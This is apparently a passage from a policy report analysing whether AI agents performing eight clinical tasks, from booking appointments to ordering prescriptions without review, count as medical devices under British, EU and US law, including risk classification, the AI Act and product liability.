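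### Does filing without review make a device?

The unreviewed product in Example 8 saves finished notes to the patient record, and it also works out which follow-up tests the patient needs and orders them. The MHRA treats the combination as a device, so it is unclear whether saving unreviewed notes alone would make a product a device.

Storing a note without clinician review probably would not make an agent a medical device, because the Regulations define a device by its purpose and storing a note is not a listed purpose. However, all five of the MHRA's non-device examples include review by a clinician, so a maker that removes this step cannot cite any of them as a precedent. The MHRA also stresses that the product in Example 8 takes actions that a professional would otherwise "take or oversee".

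The uncertainty affects task 4 in the clinic. The product in Example 4 suggests codes for a clinician to accept or reject, but the clinic's agent enters codes directly. A coder later checks a sample, and the rest stay in the record unreviewed. The better argument for leaving the agent outside device law is that it adds no clinical information if it enters only conditions that the notes already name.

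Review can also be weaker in practice than in principle. ai@cam (2026), the University of Cambridge's AI programme, warned that a person can remain nominally responsible for a decision that the system has already made. It was commenting on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an advisory body that the MHRA set up. The MHRA's examples do not specify how long a clinician should spend reviewing an output or what to compare it with.

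### The eight tasks by analogy

The table assumes that a company sells an agent specifically for each task.

| Task | Closest MHRA example | Would the product be a device? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Book an appointment | None | No |
| 2. Copy details into a referral form | 3 and 5 | No |
| 3. Summarise a record before a visit | 2 and 5 | Probably not, if it only repeats the record |
| 4. Enter codes already stated | 4 | Probably not, with some doubt about unreviewed entries |
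| 5. Sort results by urgency | 9 | Probably, if the agent judges the urgency |
| 6. Draft a letter suggesting a treatment change | 5, 6 and 9 | Yes, if the agent proposes the change |
| 7. Renew or order after approval | 3, 6 and 9 | Probably, if the agent chooses the drug or test |
| 8. Renew or order with no review | 8 | Yes |

Booking is administrative if the agent only finds a free slot. If it reads the referral letter and decides the patient needs to be seen within two weeks, it is judging urgency, as in task 5.

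In task 3, a summary that lists the last four kidney results repeats the record. One that adds "consider stopping ibuprofen" makes a recommendation, as the product in Example 6 does. The sentence "kidney function is declining" is a less clear case. The clinician could see the decline in the results, but the agent has interpreted them, and the MHRA's non-device examples exclude products that "derive" new information to influence a clinical decision. A cautious maker would leave that sentence out, though many clinicians would want it.

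The clinician's review also works less well in task 3 than in the MHRA's examples. Clinicians can check from memory a summary of a consultation they have just held, but not a summary of fifteen years of notes on a patient they have never met.

None of the nine products sorts test results. An agent that moves every result the laboratory has already flagged as abnormal to the top of the list only rearranges existing information. Applying a clinic's fixed rule, such as putting potassium results above 6 mmol/L first, is also close to plain sorting, because the clinic made the medical judgement when it wrote the rule. But if the agent weighs each result against the patient's history and decides that one matters more than another, the ranking is new clinical information that clinicians rely on when they choose what to open first.

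The MHRA's explanations of its examples refer to "prediction" and "prognosis" as medical purposes, but the British Regulations do not include those words. A maker whose product only predicted which patients would deteriorate could argue that the MHRA had gone beyond the law. The argument would be weaker for a product that sorts patients by urgency, because a hospital buys that function to monitor and treat patients sooner.

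The status of the letter in task 6 depends on whether the clinician or the agent proposed the drug change. If the clinician has decided to replace one blood pressure drug with another and asks the agent to write to the patient's GP, the agent is drafting a letter from existing information, as in Example 5. If the agent reads the record and proposes the new drug, it does what the products in Examples 6 and 9 do. The clinician edits and signs the letter in both cases, and the wording could be identical.

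Task 7 divides in the same way. If a clinician decides to renew a prescription and the agent only fills in the order, the task resembles Example 3, in which the clinician confirms entries for medicines lists and order sets. If the agent selects the drug, the dose or the test, the clinician is reviewing a recommendation, and Examples 6 and 9 fell under device law despite such review.

Task 8 matches Example 8 when the agent decides what the patient needs. If a narrower product only resubmitted the repeat prescriptions a patient requests, with the same drug and dose, the MHRA would probably still see this as an action that a professional would otherwise take or oversee. The maker could call the product clerical because it analyses nothing, but somebody has to decide whether the patient should keep taking the drug, and without a review the agent's submission determines whether the patient continues.

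### A general agent with no medical claim

The clinic's own agent differs from all these products because its vendor has not offered it for any clinical task. The MHRA says user misuse and unintended outputs "do not inherently introduce new intended purposes". One invented diagnosis does not make a scribe a device and, by the same reasoning, a clinician's instruction that the vendor never suggested does not make a browser agent one.

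Two other passages in the guidance are less favourable to vendors. The MHRA expects makers to design products that behave consistently with their stated purpose, and to consider what a reasonable user would expect from the product's design and presentation. So a maker that says its scribe only summarises should stop the underlying model from answering questions about treatment.

The test is much harder to apply to a general agent. A vendor that offers help with any task on any website has a stated purpose so broad that suggesting a treatment falls within it. A reasonable user might also expect the agent to attempt clinical work because it attempts everything else. If that expectation were enough to make the agent a device, every general chatbot would be one too, which seems too broad to fit the definition in the Regulations.

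Under current law, a general agent whose vendor makes no medical claim is probably not a medical device in Great Britain for any of the eight tasks, including ordering tests with no review. A company would have to comply with device law before selling an agent for task 8, but a clinic could get the same orders from a general agent whose vendor has no device duties. A hospital might take on a manufacturer's duties by giving the agent a medical purpose, but that depends on separate rules.

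An update can change the vendor's position. The MHRA expects makers to reconsider device status whenever they change a product, and to assess each function separately. A ready-made command for ranking test results would therefore probably count as a medical function in Great Britain too.

### Risk classes and Northern Ireland

Great Britain still uses the classification rules from the old EU directive 93/42, which sort devices into Classes I, IIa, IIb and III. The manufacturer of an ordinary Class I device declares for itself that the device meets the requirements. An approved body must certify devices in Class IIa and above.

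The MHRA considers two rules most relevant to scribes. Under Rule 10, a device for diagnosis is in Class IIa if it allows "direct diagnosis". Devices that monitor vital processes are also in Class IIa, or in Class IIb if a change in the measurement could mean immediate danger to the patient. Under Rule 12, active devices that no other rule covers are in Class I. An active device is broadly one that needs a power source, and software counts as active.

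Software allows direct diagnosis if it meets any one of three conditions:

- It provides the diagnosis by itself.
- It provides decisive information for making a diagnosis.
- Its maker claims that it can perform diagnostic tasks as a clinician does, or support a clinician in performing them.

The MHRA reads "decisive information" broadly enough to include an estimate of the probability that a patient has a disease, if the maker intends clinicians to rely on it when choosing treatment. An agent that ranks test results by the likelihood of sepsis would therefore probably be in Class IIa. The condition on claims could also apply to the scribe in Example 7, because "guides diagnosis" sounds like support for a clinician's diagnostic work. The advertisement that made the scribe a device might then also mean that its maker has to pay for outside certification.

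Treatment fits these rules less well. An agent that renews prescriptions without review makes no diagnosis, so on a literal reading of Rules 10 and 12 its maker could place it in Class I and certify it itself. An agent that suggests possible diagnoses for a clinician to decide on could be in the higher Class IIa, even though the prescribing agent seems more dangerous because nobody checks its prescriptions before they take effect. This mismatch arises because Rule 10 depends on diagnosis and vital signs, and neither rule depends on how much the software does without a human. The MHRA might dispute the literal reading, for instance by arguing that deciding to continue a drug involves assessing the patient's condition.

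The British rules cover England, Wales and Scotland. In Northern Ireland, the EU's Medical Device Regulation applies under the Windsor Framework, the UK-EU agreement on trade there. The EU has different classification rules, so the same product could be in one risk class in Belfast and another in Birmingham.

### What the NHS requires of products that are not devices

Before July 2026, many NHS buyers expected a scribe to be a registered device. In April 2025, NHS England, which oversees the health service in England, published guidance on AI scribes. NHS England considered products that use generative AI to summarise likely to be medical devices, and expected them to have at least Class I status. The MHRA has now decided that device law does not cover a product that only summarises a consultation for a clinician to review.

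The change has a limited effect on testing, because no outside body examined most Class I products before sale. But the maker of a summarising scribe no longer has a device manufacturer's duties, such as reporting serious incidents to the MHRA. The MHRA's guidance does not cover such products, and the agency advises healthcare users to consider what information and practices they need to use them safely.

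In England, two NHS clinical safety standards apply to health IT systems, whether or not they are medical devices. DCB0129 covers the organisations that make the systems, and DCB0160 covers the health organisations that deploy them. Under both, the organisation lists the ways the system could harm patients, scores each hazard by severity and likelihood, reduces the unacceptable risks and writes up its case that the system is safe. A clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician, oversees this work. NHS England was reviewing both standards in 2025, so a clinic should check which versions are in force.

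For the clinic's browser agent, DCB0160 is the more useful of the two. The hospital would have to consider hazards such as a summary that omits an allergy, a referral that contains another patient's history, or an urgent result near the bottom of the list. It could then give the agent a read-only login for tasks 3 and 5, and set the record system to accept orders only after a clinician approves them. These controls work better than written instructions to staff to be careful. For devices, the MHRA likewise ranks warnings as the weakest way to reduce risk.

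DCB0129 helps less, because it is written for suppliers that know they are making a health IT system. A supplier of a general-purpose browser agent has probably not appointed a clinical safety officer or listed clinical hazards. The hospital then has to do its own assessment without the supplier's documents, for software that the supplier may update at any time. Agents in MedCUA-Bench did far worse on a real record system than on imitations, so a hospital would also need to test the agent on its own system before using it.

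A receptionist who starts using an agent without telling anyone bypasses this process. The hospital still has its duties, but its safety officer cannot assess software they don't know about.

### The National Commission and the government's response

The MHRA launched the National Commission in September 2025 to advise on a new framework. The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) explains that the remit extended beyond devices to accountability, clinical practice and how organisations govern their use of AI. The Commission published its final report, with 44 recommendations, on 10 September 2026. The MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026) reports that the government accepted all 44 on 6 October and sets out first steps for each. Acceptance does not amend the 2002 Regulations, so the existing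 definition of a device still applies.

According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the Commission wants a clearer definition of a medical device, so that makers know when device law covers software and AI. It also wants a classification system that deals with the "known limitations" of self-declared Class I, since some products may need more than self-registration before anyone uses them. If the revised system took account of how independently software acts, it could close the gap for an agent that renews prescriptions without review, but only if the agent is a medical device in the first place.

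Other proposals depend on a manufacturer that accepts its role. The Commission suggests staged authorisation, in which a device first goes to healthcare providers that can manage its risks while the maker collects evidence for full approval. A general agent vendor does not seek approval for medical use, so it has no reason to apply. The Commission also wants contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers to set out each side's risk controls, partly so that front-line staff do not carry the whole burden. A hospital could ask an agent vendor for such a contract, but a clinic that signs up online will usually get the vendor's standard terms.

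The Commission's shared-responsibility model is more promising for agents that are not devices, because it gives duties to healthcare providers and professionals. But HTN reports that the proposed AI readiness toolkit would be tailored to specific medical products, which suggests that it is meant for devices. HTN's account of the recommendations does not mention general-purpose AI or agents.

The Commission did discuss agents during its work. According to minutes seen by the Health Service Journal, commissioners advised that AI systems should progress as human professionals do, showing their capability over time before taking on riskier work. The journal's account appears in Patient Safety Learning's *Judge advanced AI systems like doctors, says government review*. In the clinic, the agent might start with bookings, move on to referral forms after some months of good results, and place orders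 only much later. It is sensible for a hospital to do this now, whatever the agent's legal status. One difficulty is that, unlike a junior doctor who has earned more responsibility, an agent can change overnight if the vendor replaces its model, so the hospital would have to decide which updates send the agent back to an earlier stage.

The sector is divided on how far device law should reach. HTN reports that 73% of respondents to a survey in the Commission's research disagreed that the current framework is sufficient to ensure safety and performance standards. techUK, a trade association for technology companies, asked the MHRA to clarify classification so that device law would not unintentionally capture "shadow or general" AI. Making every general agent a device would burden vendors whose customers mostly use agents for tasks such as booking travel and filling in spreadsheets, but the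 present rule leaves hospitals to discover the risks of unreviewed orders on their own. Placing duties on hospitals for particular uses would avoid both problems, provided that hospitals knew which agents their staff were using.

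## How the EU treats each task

The MHRA reasons from worked examples about AI scribes, whereas EU regulators work from general guidance on healthcare software. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), a committee of member state representatives chaired by the Commission, first issued this guidance in 2019. The current edition is *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (MDCG, 2025), usually cited as MDCG 2019-11 rev.1. The European Commission announced it in *Update MDCG 2019-11 rev.1* on 17 June 2025. Only the CJEU can interpret EU law with binding effect, but manufacturers and notified bodies rely on the guidance in practice. Sobande's *European Revision of Primary Software Guidance (MDCG 2019-11 Revision 1)* (2025) found no substantive changes in the new edition, but one added line about searching matters a good deal for agents.

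### The five questions

To decide whether software is a medical device, a manufacturer answers five questions in order:

1. Is the product software, meaning a set of instructions that turns input data into output data?
2. Is it an accessory to a medical device, software that drives or influences a device, or one of the cosmetic and similar products that the MDR lists in Annex XVI? If so, the rules for those products apply.
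3. Does it do more with data than store, archive, communicate, losslessly compress or simply search them? If not, it is not a device.
4. Does it act for the benefit of individual patients? Software that only compiles population statistics or displays a medical atlas does not.
5. Does its manufacturer intend it for one of the medical purposes in the MDR?

Every browser agent passes question 1. Question 2 would cover an agent only if its vendor offered it for operating a medical device, such as an infusion pump with a web console. How the EU treats the eight tasks therefore depends on the last three questions.

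MDCG lists invoicing, staff planning, e-mailing, word processing and data parsing (splitting text into usable fields) as non-medical purposes. A browser agent in a clinic spends much of its time on such work. Searching is harder to classify. The 2019 edition of MDCG's guidance excluded "simple search", meaning retrieving records that match given criteria. The revised edition adds that a search using natural language processing is not simple if it contributes to a medical purpose. If a clinician asks for the patient's latest blood sugar result, the agent matches a test name and a date. If the clinician asks for anything in the notes that might explain breathlessness, the agent has to judge which entries are relevant to a diagnosis, and a product sold for that would pass question 3.

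A search tool can be certified as a medical device. Prof Valmed uses OpenAI's ChatGPT 4.0 to search a curated database of guidelines and published literature. In 2025 it became the first language-model tool to get a CE mark, as a Class IIb device, according to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*. Its maker offers it for clinical decision support, whereas OpenAI offered the underlying model for general use, and the product became a device without the model having to change.

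None of the EU's five questions covers risk of harm, which MDCG says "is not a criterion on whether the software qualifies as a medical device". Software that only copies patient histories into forms is therefore not regulated as a device, even though a referral containing another patient's history could lead to the wrong operation. The questions don't cover human review either, whereas all five of the MHRA's non-device examples include a clinician who checks the output.

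### The eight tasks under the five questions

The table again assumes that a company sells an agent specifically for each task.

| Task | Deciding point | Would the product be a device? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Book an appointment | Scheduling is not a medical purpose | No |
| 2. Copy details into a referral form | The agent moves data without changing them | No |
| 3. Summarise a record before a visit | Whether selecting information is part of diagnosis | Disputed |
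| 4. Enter codes already stated | Whether the agent only converts what the notes state | Probably not, with some dispute |
| 5. Sort results by urgency | Whether the agent judges the urgency | Yes, if it does |
| 6. Draft a letter suggesting a treatment change | Whether the agent proposes the change | Yes, if it does |
| 7. Renew or order after approval | Whether the agent chooses the drug or test | Yes, if it does |
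| 8. Renew or order with no review | The same, plus whether continuing a drug is itself a treatment decision | Yes if the agent chooses, otherwise arguable |

MDCG lists appointment scheduling among the things hospital information systems do without being devices. Copying a name and date of birth into a referral form also raises no difficulty. Filling in the patient's history is harder to classify, because the agent may have to choose which parts a cardiologist needs. If it does, it is doing a version of task 3.

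In its May 2025 draft of the revision, MDCG gave an example close to task 5. A laboratory module is a device if it assesses how critical the required tests are and reorders them using patient data. The module changes the order in which a laboratory runs tests, while the clinic's agent sorts finished results, but both judge urgency from information about a patient. However, MDCG does not count software as a diagnostic device for laboratory samples if it only compares results with limits the user has set. A list of every potassium result above 6 mmol/L would therefore probably not be a device, as in Great Britain. That argument is weaker if the maker sells the list as patient monitoring, because MDCG also warns in the draft that threshold alerts in telemedicine may be devices when their maker intends them for a medical purpose.

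The EU has a separate regulation, 2017/746, for in vitro diagnostic devices, which examine samples such as blood. Software that produces medical information from laboratory results alone falls under that regulation instead of the MDR. If the software also uses the patient's history or scans, the manufacturer has to work out which data mainly determine the result to establish which regulation applies. A product for task 5 could move from one regulation to the other if its maker lets it read clinic letters. Regulation 2017/746 has its own risk classes, A to D, and a notified body normally has to certify everything above Class A.

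Task 6 is the clearest case. MDCG treats decision support software as a device when it combines medical knowledge with a patient's data to recommend treatment. Its May 2025 draft applies this to products that work inside a record system, such as one that suggests a different dose for a patient with kidney impairment. If the clinician has already decided on the change, the agent is only drafting correspondence, which is word processing and not a medical purpose.

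The result is less satisfactory for tasks 7 and 8. MDCG lists a link to drug prescription and dispensing systems as an example of a module that is not a device. The maker of a narrow product that resubmits last month's prescription unchanged could claim that the product is such a link, since it communicates an order and analyses nothing. The maker could claim this whether or not a clinician approves the order, because none of the five questions concerns clinician review. In Great Britain, the MHRA would probably object that the product takes an action a professional would otherwise take or oversee. An EU regulator would have to argue from the list of purposes instead, perhaps by treating a product sold to renew prescriptions without clinician review as one that decides to continue treatment. That seems the better view, but a manufacturer could reasonably contest it.

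The clinic's own agent, however, is probably not a device in the EU for any of the eight tasks, including task 8, because its vendor has not sold it for any of them. It easily passes question 3, since it rewrites and generates text, and its work on one patient's record may well benefit that patient. It fails question 5 because its vendor intends no medical purpose, and Recital 19 excludes general software even in a healthcare setting. A strong general agent may be able to do all eight tasks, but ability without an intended medical purpose does not make it a device, as Bird & Bird's *Is your healthcare AI tool a medical device?* concludes from *Diagramm Halbach*.

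*Revised guidance on classification of Medical Device Software in the EU* (Sideri, 2025) describes how the revised guidance clarifies the treatment of products made up of modules. If a vendor adds a results-sorting module to a general agent, the module can be a device while the rest of the agent is not, provided the vendor marks the boundary clearly. However, in its May 2025 draft, MDCG expects the module's manufacturer to test the surrounding interface as well, because clinicians use the module through it. For an agent, that interface includes the model that decides where to click.

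### The dispute over summaries and codes

Blatti (2025), in *When Are LLMs for Clinical Documentation Considered Medical Devices*, argues that tools that transcribe consultations or summarise records should count as devices, even though they never offer a diagnosis. Blatti addresses the last three of MDCG's questions in turn.

On question 3, Blatti argues that a language model writes a summary by predicting one word fragment after another, so it generates new text and may add or lose information. In one study that Blatti cites, 1.47% of 12,999 sentences in model-written clinical notes contained invented material, and 44% of those inventions were serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment. The models also left out 3.45% of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts. Storage and messaging systems don't behave like this. This step is sound but establishes little, because a model that drafts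 a staff newsletter also generates new text.

On question 4, Blatti interprets "benefit" using the MDR's definition of clinical benefit, which includes a positive impact on patient management. A tool that helps a doctor grasp a patient's history faster improves the management of that patient, but an appointment system does too. On this reading, almost all hospital software except statistics and reference works would pass question 4, and question 5 would have to separate medical devices from other software.

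The dispute is therefore over question 5. Blatti notes that the MDR does not define diagnosis, and that medical writers use the word both for the conclusion and for the whole process of reaching it, from taking the patient's history through examination and tests. An MRI scanner is a medical device because it supplies information on which a doctor bases a diagnosis, even though it does not make the diagnosis itself. Blatti argues that a summarising tool also supplies such information when it removes what it treats as irrelevant and leaves the doctor with the rest.

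The opposing reading distinguishes informing a doctor from having a medical purpose. MDCG excludes record systems that replace paper files, although doctors diagnose from those records, so contributing to diagnosis cannot be enough on its own to make software a device. MDCG also puts speech-to-text systems among the communication systems that are normally not devices. Unlike a scanner, a summary measures nothing new about the patient and only repeats what colleagues have written. Sidley, writing after *Diagramm Halbach*, suggests that scribes and tools that draft referral letters or structure notes may count as administrative.

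Blatti acknowledges that most scholars who have considered such tools lean towards the opposite view, and cites Schoonbeek and colleagues (2024), who compared physicians' summaries with a language model's. Blatti also cites *Is my LLM application considered a medical device under the MDR?* (Workum and colleagues, 2025) for the principle that software developed for general purposes typically does not qualify as a medical device. That principle is compatible with Blatti's position, since Blatti's examples are products built or adapted for healthcare. Even if Blatti is right about those products, the clinic's general agent does not become a device by summarising a record.

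The question remains open for products sold to hospitals. Stephen Gilbert, who helped examine the "AI Doctor" app, thinks the device status of summarising tools can be argued either way, according to Citeline's *AI Clinical Summarization Tools Sit In 'Regulatory Grey Area', Experts Warn*. Much seems to depend on how much the tool selects. Listing the last four kidney results in date order involves no clinical choice, but an agent that reduces fifteen years of notes to ten lines has to select what matters, and a doctor with eight minutes for the visit will probably not look for what it left out. Blatti's argument is strongest for such summaries. Hardian Health's *Are LLM-based ambient scribes and clinical summarisers medical devices?* describes discharge tools that go further, drafting recommended follow-up as well as an account of the hospital stay. A recommendation that the tool works out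 for itself is decision support.

The case for treating task 4 as medical is weaker. Entering a code for a diagnosis already in the notes converts it from one format to another, and hospitals use many of the codes for billing and statistics. Blatti's reasoning would better fit a product that reads the notes and proposes a diagnosis nobody wrote down, which would be a device under either interpretation.

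Blatti wants MDCG to settle the matter and concedes that device status could severely slow the growth of the market for these tools. One reason is that a summarising tool that qualifies as a device in the EU will rarely fall in the lowest risk class.

### Rule 11 and the risk classes

The MDR has a classification rule written for software, Rule 11, which the British regulations lack. It works as follows.

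| Software that its maker intends to | Class |
|---|---|
| Provide "information which is used to take decisions with diagnosis or therapeutic purposes" | IIa |
| Do the same, where the decisions may cause serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention | IIb |
| Do the same, where the decisions may cause death or irreversible deterioration | III |
| Monitor physiological processes | IIa |
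| Monitor vital parameters whose changes could mean immediate danger | IIb |
| Do anything else | I |

Little software falls in the last row, Class I, because almost any program with a medical purpose provides information that somebody uses to decide about diagnosis or treatment. MDCG reads the first row as a general description of how medical device software works. Its examples of Class I software are an app that estimates fertile days for people trying to conceive and one that turns symbols into speech for people who have difficulty communicating. Only a Class I manufacturer can certify its own product, so most medical software needs a notified body.

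MDCG also offers a grid, borrowed from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), to help manufacturers choose between the higher classes. It combines the seriousness of the patient's condition with whether the software's output informs clinical management, drives it, or itself treats or diagnoses. Software that ranks chemotherapy options for a doctor is in Class IIa because it only informs a decision, even though cancer is a critical condition. Triage counts as driving management, so a product that sorts patients' results and scans for signs of a critical illness would be in Class IIb if the MDR applied. A product that renewed prescriptions for blood thinners without review would arguably be in Class III, because it would be treating patients in a critical situation.

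The range of drugs also matters, because the strictest applicable rule determines a product's class. A company could probably sell an agent for renewing hay fever tablets in Class IIa. If it offered the same agent for every drug in the hospital, the most dangerous drug would determine its class. Class III normally requires a clinical investigation. In April 2026 the EU's device database listed only three independent software products in Class III, all for programming implanted nerve stimulators, according to COCIR's *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026).

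Great Britain treats the same products differently, as task 6 shows. An agent that reads the record and proposes a new blood pressure drug provides information for a treatment decision, so in the EU it is at least in Class IIa and a notified body must certify it. In Great Britain, on a literal reading of Rules 10 and 12, it would be in Class I and its manufacturer could certify it without outside help.

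A weakness of the European grid is its distinction between informing and driving a decision. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that manufacturers express this distinction through the intended purpose, while AI systems' practical influence depends on how people behave. A company may describe its sorted list as information for the clinician to consider, but if clinicians open results in the listed order every morning, the list drives their work regardless of the instructions for use.

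### The proposed new Rule 11

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revised Rule 11 as part of its wider amendments to the device regulations. The proposed text starts from Class I and then sets out exceptions. It would cover software whose output "confers a clinical benefit" and serves purposes such as diagnosis, monitoring or treatment. The exceptions are:

- Class III for a critical situation with a risk of causing death or irreversible deterioration.
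- Class IIb for a serious situation with a risk of causing serious deterioration or a surgical intervention, or for driving clinical management in a critical situation.
- Class IIa for a non-serious situation, for driving management in a serious one, or for informing management in a critical or serious one.

COCIR, the trade association for medical imaging, radiotherapy and health IT companies, supports revising the rule but objects to this wording. Its strongest objection is that if critical, serious and non-serious situations all lead to Class IIa or above, nothing seems to be left for Class I, the promised default. The Commission presumably did not intend this, since it wanted classes that reflect actual risk, but a notified body has to apply the rule as written.

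COCIR also argues that "inform" and "drive" are too vague to carry more legal weight. Under the current rule, software in either category usually needs a notified body, so putting it in the wrong one matters little. If a new rule opened up Class I, the category could determine whether any outside body examines the product, and a manufacturer could choose the category through its wording. COCIR finds "risk of causing" unclear too, because the proposal does not specify whether the risk comes from the output, the disease or the way people use the software. It adds that the Commission took its categories from a 2014 IMDRF document, although the forum published newer thinking in 2025 that gives more weight to control and oversight.

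COCIR would replace the distinction with a test of whether a health professional oversees the output. Software for non-serious conditions would stay in Class I. For serious and critical conditions, software with oversight would be in Class IIa, and software without it in Class IIb or III. It is the first of these tests that would separate the clinic's last two tasks. An agent that renewed a blood thinner after a doctor approved it would be in Class IIa, while one that renewed it with no one involved would be in Class III.

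The proposal is less strict than that example suggests. COCIR counts a doctor as overseeing the software whether the doctor approves each output or only monitors performance over time, for instance on a dashboard that detects declining accuracy. It says oversight must be "real and effective, not merely nominal or retrospective", but such a dashboard cannot stop an individual wrong prescription. A company could add one to an agent that orders drugs without review and claim Class IIa. Manufacturers would also keep some control over their own class, because the test concerns how they intend people to use the output. COCIR's members would benefit from lower classes, so its definition of oversight deserves a careful reading, but its criticism of the Commission's drafting holds up regardless of its motives.

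The Commission's text is a proposal that the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have to agree on. COCIR was still urging legislators to rewrite the rule in April 2026. Until they adopt a new text, manufacturers must use the existing Rule 11.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, places its heaviest duties on AI systems that it calls high-risk. As the International Bar Association's *AI based medical devices* explains, Article 6 makes an AI system high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and a third party must assess the device. Software that Rule 11 places in Class IIa or above needs a notified body, so an AI product for task 5 or 6 will usually also be high-risk. Its provider has to manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep logs and design the system so that people can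 oversee it. A Class I product that its manufacturer certifies alone is not high-risk by this route.

Annex III of the Act lists uses that make a system high-risk even if it is not a medical device. A few concern health, including sorting patients in emergency care, prioritising emergency calls, deciding for a public authority who is eligible for healthcare services, and setting health insurance prices. Most of the clinic's tasks are not on the list. Sorting routine blood results is probably not emergency triage, but a product that ranked patients arriving at an emergency department would be covered. The Act also exempts some Annex III systems that perform only a narrow procedural task.

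The AI Act also relies on the intended purpose that the provider states in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. If nobody offers a general browser agent for triage, a clinic's use of it to sort patients therefore does not alone make it high-risk, unless the clinic takes on the provider's duties by giving the agent that purpose.

Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which began to apply in August 2025. They must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, which could include a patient's death after an agent's mistake. None of these duties requires a developer to test how well its model summarises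 a patient record or places an order, so meeting them does not replace the clinical evidence that device law requires.

The high-risk duties are not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026). The earlier date applies to Annex III uses, and the later one to AI in products that already have their own safety legislation, such as medical devices. A manufacturer that sells a results-sorting device must comply with the MDR now but has until August 2028 to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The Commission's December 2025 proposal could reduce those requirements by moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which most high-risk duties do not apply directly.

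### Liability whether or not the agent is a device

The new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to the same agent after somebody has suffered harm. It lets a person claim compensation from a manufacturer for damage that a defective product caused, without proving negligence. The directive treats software as a product, including AI systems accessed through the cloud. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date. The 1985 directive still governs older products.

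The directive applies whether or not the agent is a medical device. A browser agent is a product, just as a certified scan reader is, so a patient injured by an order placed without review in task 8 could sue the vendor even though the vendor never made a medical claim. The MDR's test is intended purpose, but a product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a court must take its "reasonably foreseeable use" into account. A vendor that knows clinics let its agent log in to record systems will find it hard to argue that clinical use was unforeseeable. Clear warnings against such use would help the vendor's case, but a warning does not make a defective product safe, and a contract with the hospital cannot exclude the vendor's liability to the patient.

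The patient still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. Proving a defect may be difficult, because an agent that makes occasional mistakes may still be as safe as people are entitled to expect. Vendors could argue that receptionists make mistakes too. The directive eases this burden by requiring courts to presume a defect if the vendor fails to disclose relevant evidence, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that a defect is likely. The vendor can try to rebut the presumption. Logs of what the agent saw and clicked would be important evidence.

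A court must also presume a defect when a product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm the patient suffered. Far more of these requirements apply to a results sorter certified as a medical device than to a general agent, so a patient harmed by the general agent may have a harder case to prove over an identical error. If the patient does prove it, the vendor cannot reduce the compensation by showing a clinician should have caught the mistake, although it may be able to recover part of the cost from the hospital under national law. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a hospital that spends weeks correcting its records after an agent's errors has to rely on its contract with the vendor.

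## How the United States treats each task

British and EU regulators decide whether software is a device by interpreting a general definition. US law has a general definition too, but in 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which added a list of software functions that fall outside it as section 520(o) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. FDA explains in guidance how it interprets each item. In January 2026 it revised its guidance on clinical decision support, meaning software that gives a health professional information or recommendations about a patient's care.

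### The five exclusions

Under the official text on govinfo, the US government's publishing site, a software function with one of these purposes is not a device.

| Paragraph | Purpose | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| (A) Administrative support | Running a healthcare facility, including billing, appointment schedules, admissions and laboratory workflow | None beyond the purpose |
| (B) Wellness | Maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle | No relation to diagnosing, treating or preventing a disease |
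| (C) Patient records | Storing, transferring, converting or displaying the equivalent of a paper chart | Health professionals, or people they supervise, created, stored, transferred or reviewed the records; the records are part of certified health IT; the software does not analyse them for diagnosis or treatment |
| (D) Data transfer and display | Storing, transferring, converting or displaying test results and professionals' findings about them | No interpretation or analysis of the results |
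| (E) Decision support | Supporting a health professional's decisions about a patient | Four criteria on the data, the recommendation, its recipient and its basis |

A function that fits none of the five exclusions is a device only if it meets the general definition. A chess program, for example, fits none of them but is not a device. The exclusions matter for software that would otherwise meet the definition, such as a program that suggests treatments.

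Congress allowed FDA to regulate a function excluded under (C), (D) or (E) as a device if FDA finds that the function would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. FDA must first propose an order and allow at least 30 days for comment. Among other factors, it must consider how severe the harm could be and whether a professional has a reasonable opportunity to review the software's advice. This power does not cover administrative software, so FDA could not use it to regulate a booking agent whose mistakes delayed cancer appointments.

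The wellness exclusion covers none of the clinic's eight tasks, since all of them concern patients already in care. FDA's *Changes to Existing Medical Software Policies Resulting from Section 3060* (2019) applies the exclusion to software for fitness, relaxation or weight management that makes no claim about disease. Software that links healthy habits to a chronic disease still meets the definition of a device, but FDA does not enforce the device rules if the risk is low. According to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* (2026), the revised wellness guidance of January 2026 preserves that policy.

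### Bookings, forms, codes and summaries

Task 1 is the easiest to classify, because Congress named appointment schedules in paragraph (A). Task 2 fits the exclusion for records. Under FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022), software that helps professionals transfer, store, convert or display records in a certified system is not a device. An agent that copies a patient's history into a referral form is transferring records in this way. The agent itself will not be certified, but FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against a records function that lacks only certification.

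For task 4, FDA lists software that determines billing codes among the office functions it does not consider devices. This is broader than the MHRA's exclusion for conditions that a clinician has named. In the US, a product that infers diabetes from a mention of metformin seems to count as administrative if it does so for an insurance claim. But a diagnosis code can also end up in the patient's problem list, where the next doctor will read it as a diagnosis. A maker that sold its product for keeping problem lists up to date would have a weaker claim to the exclusion in paragraph (A).

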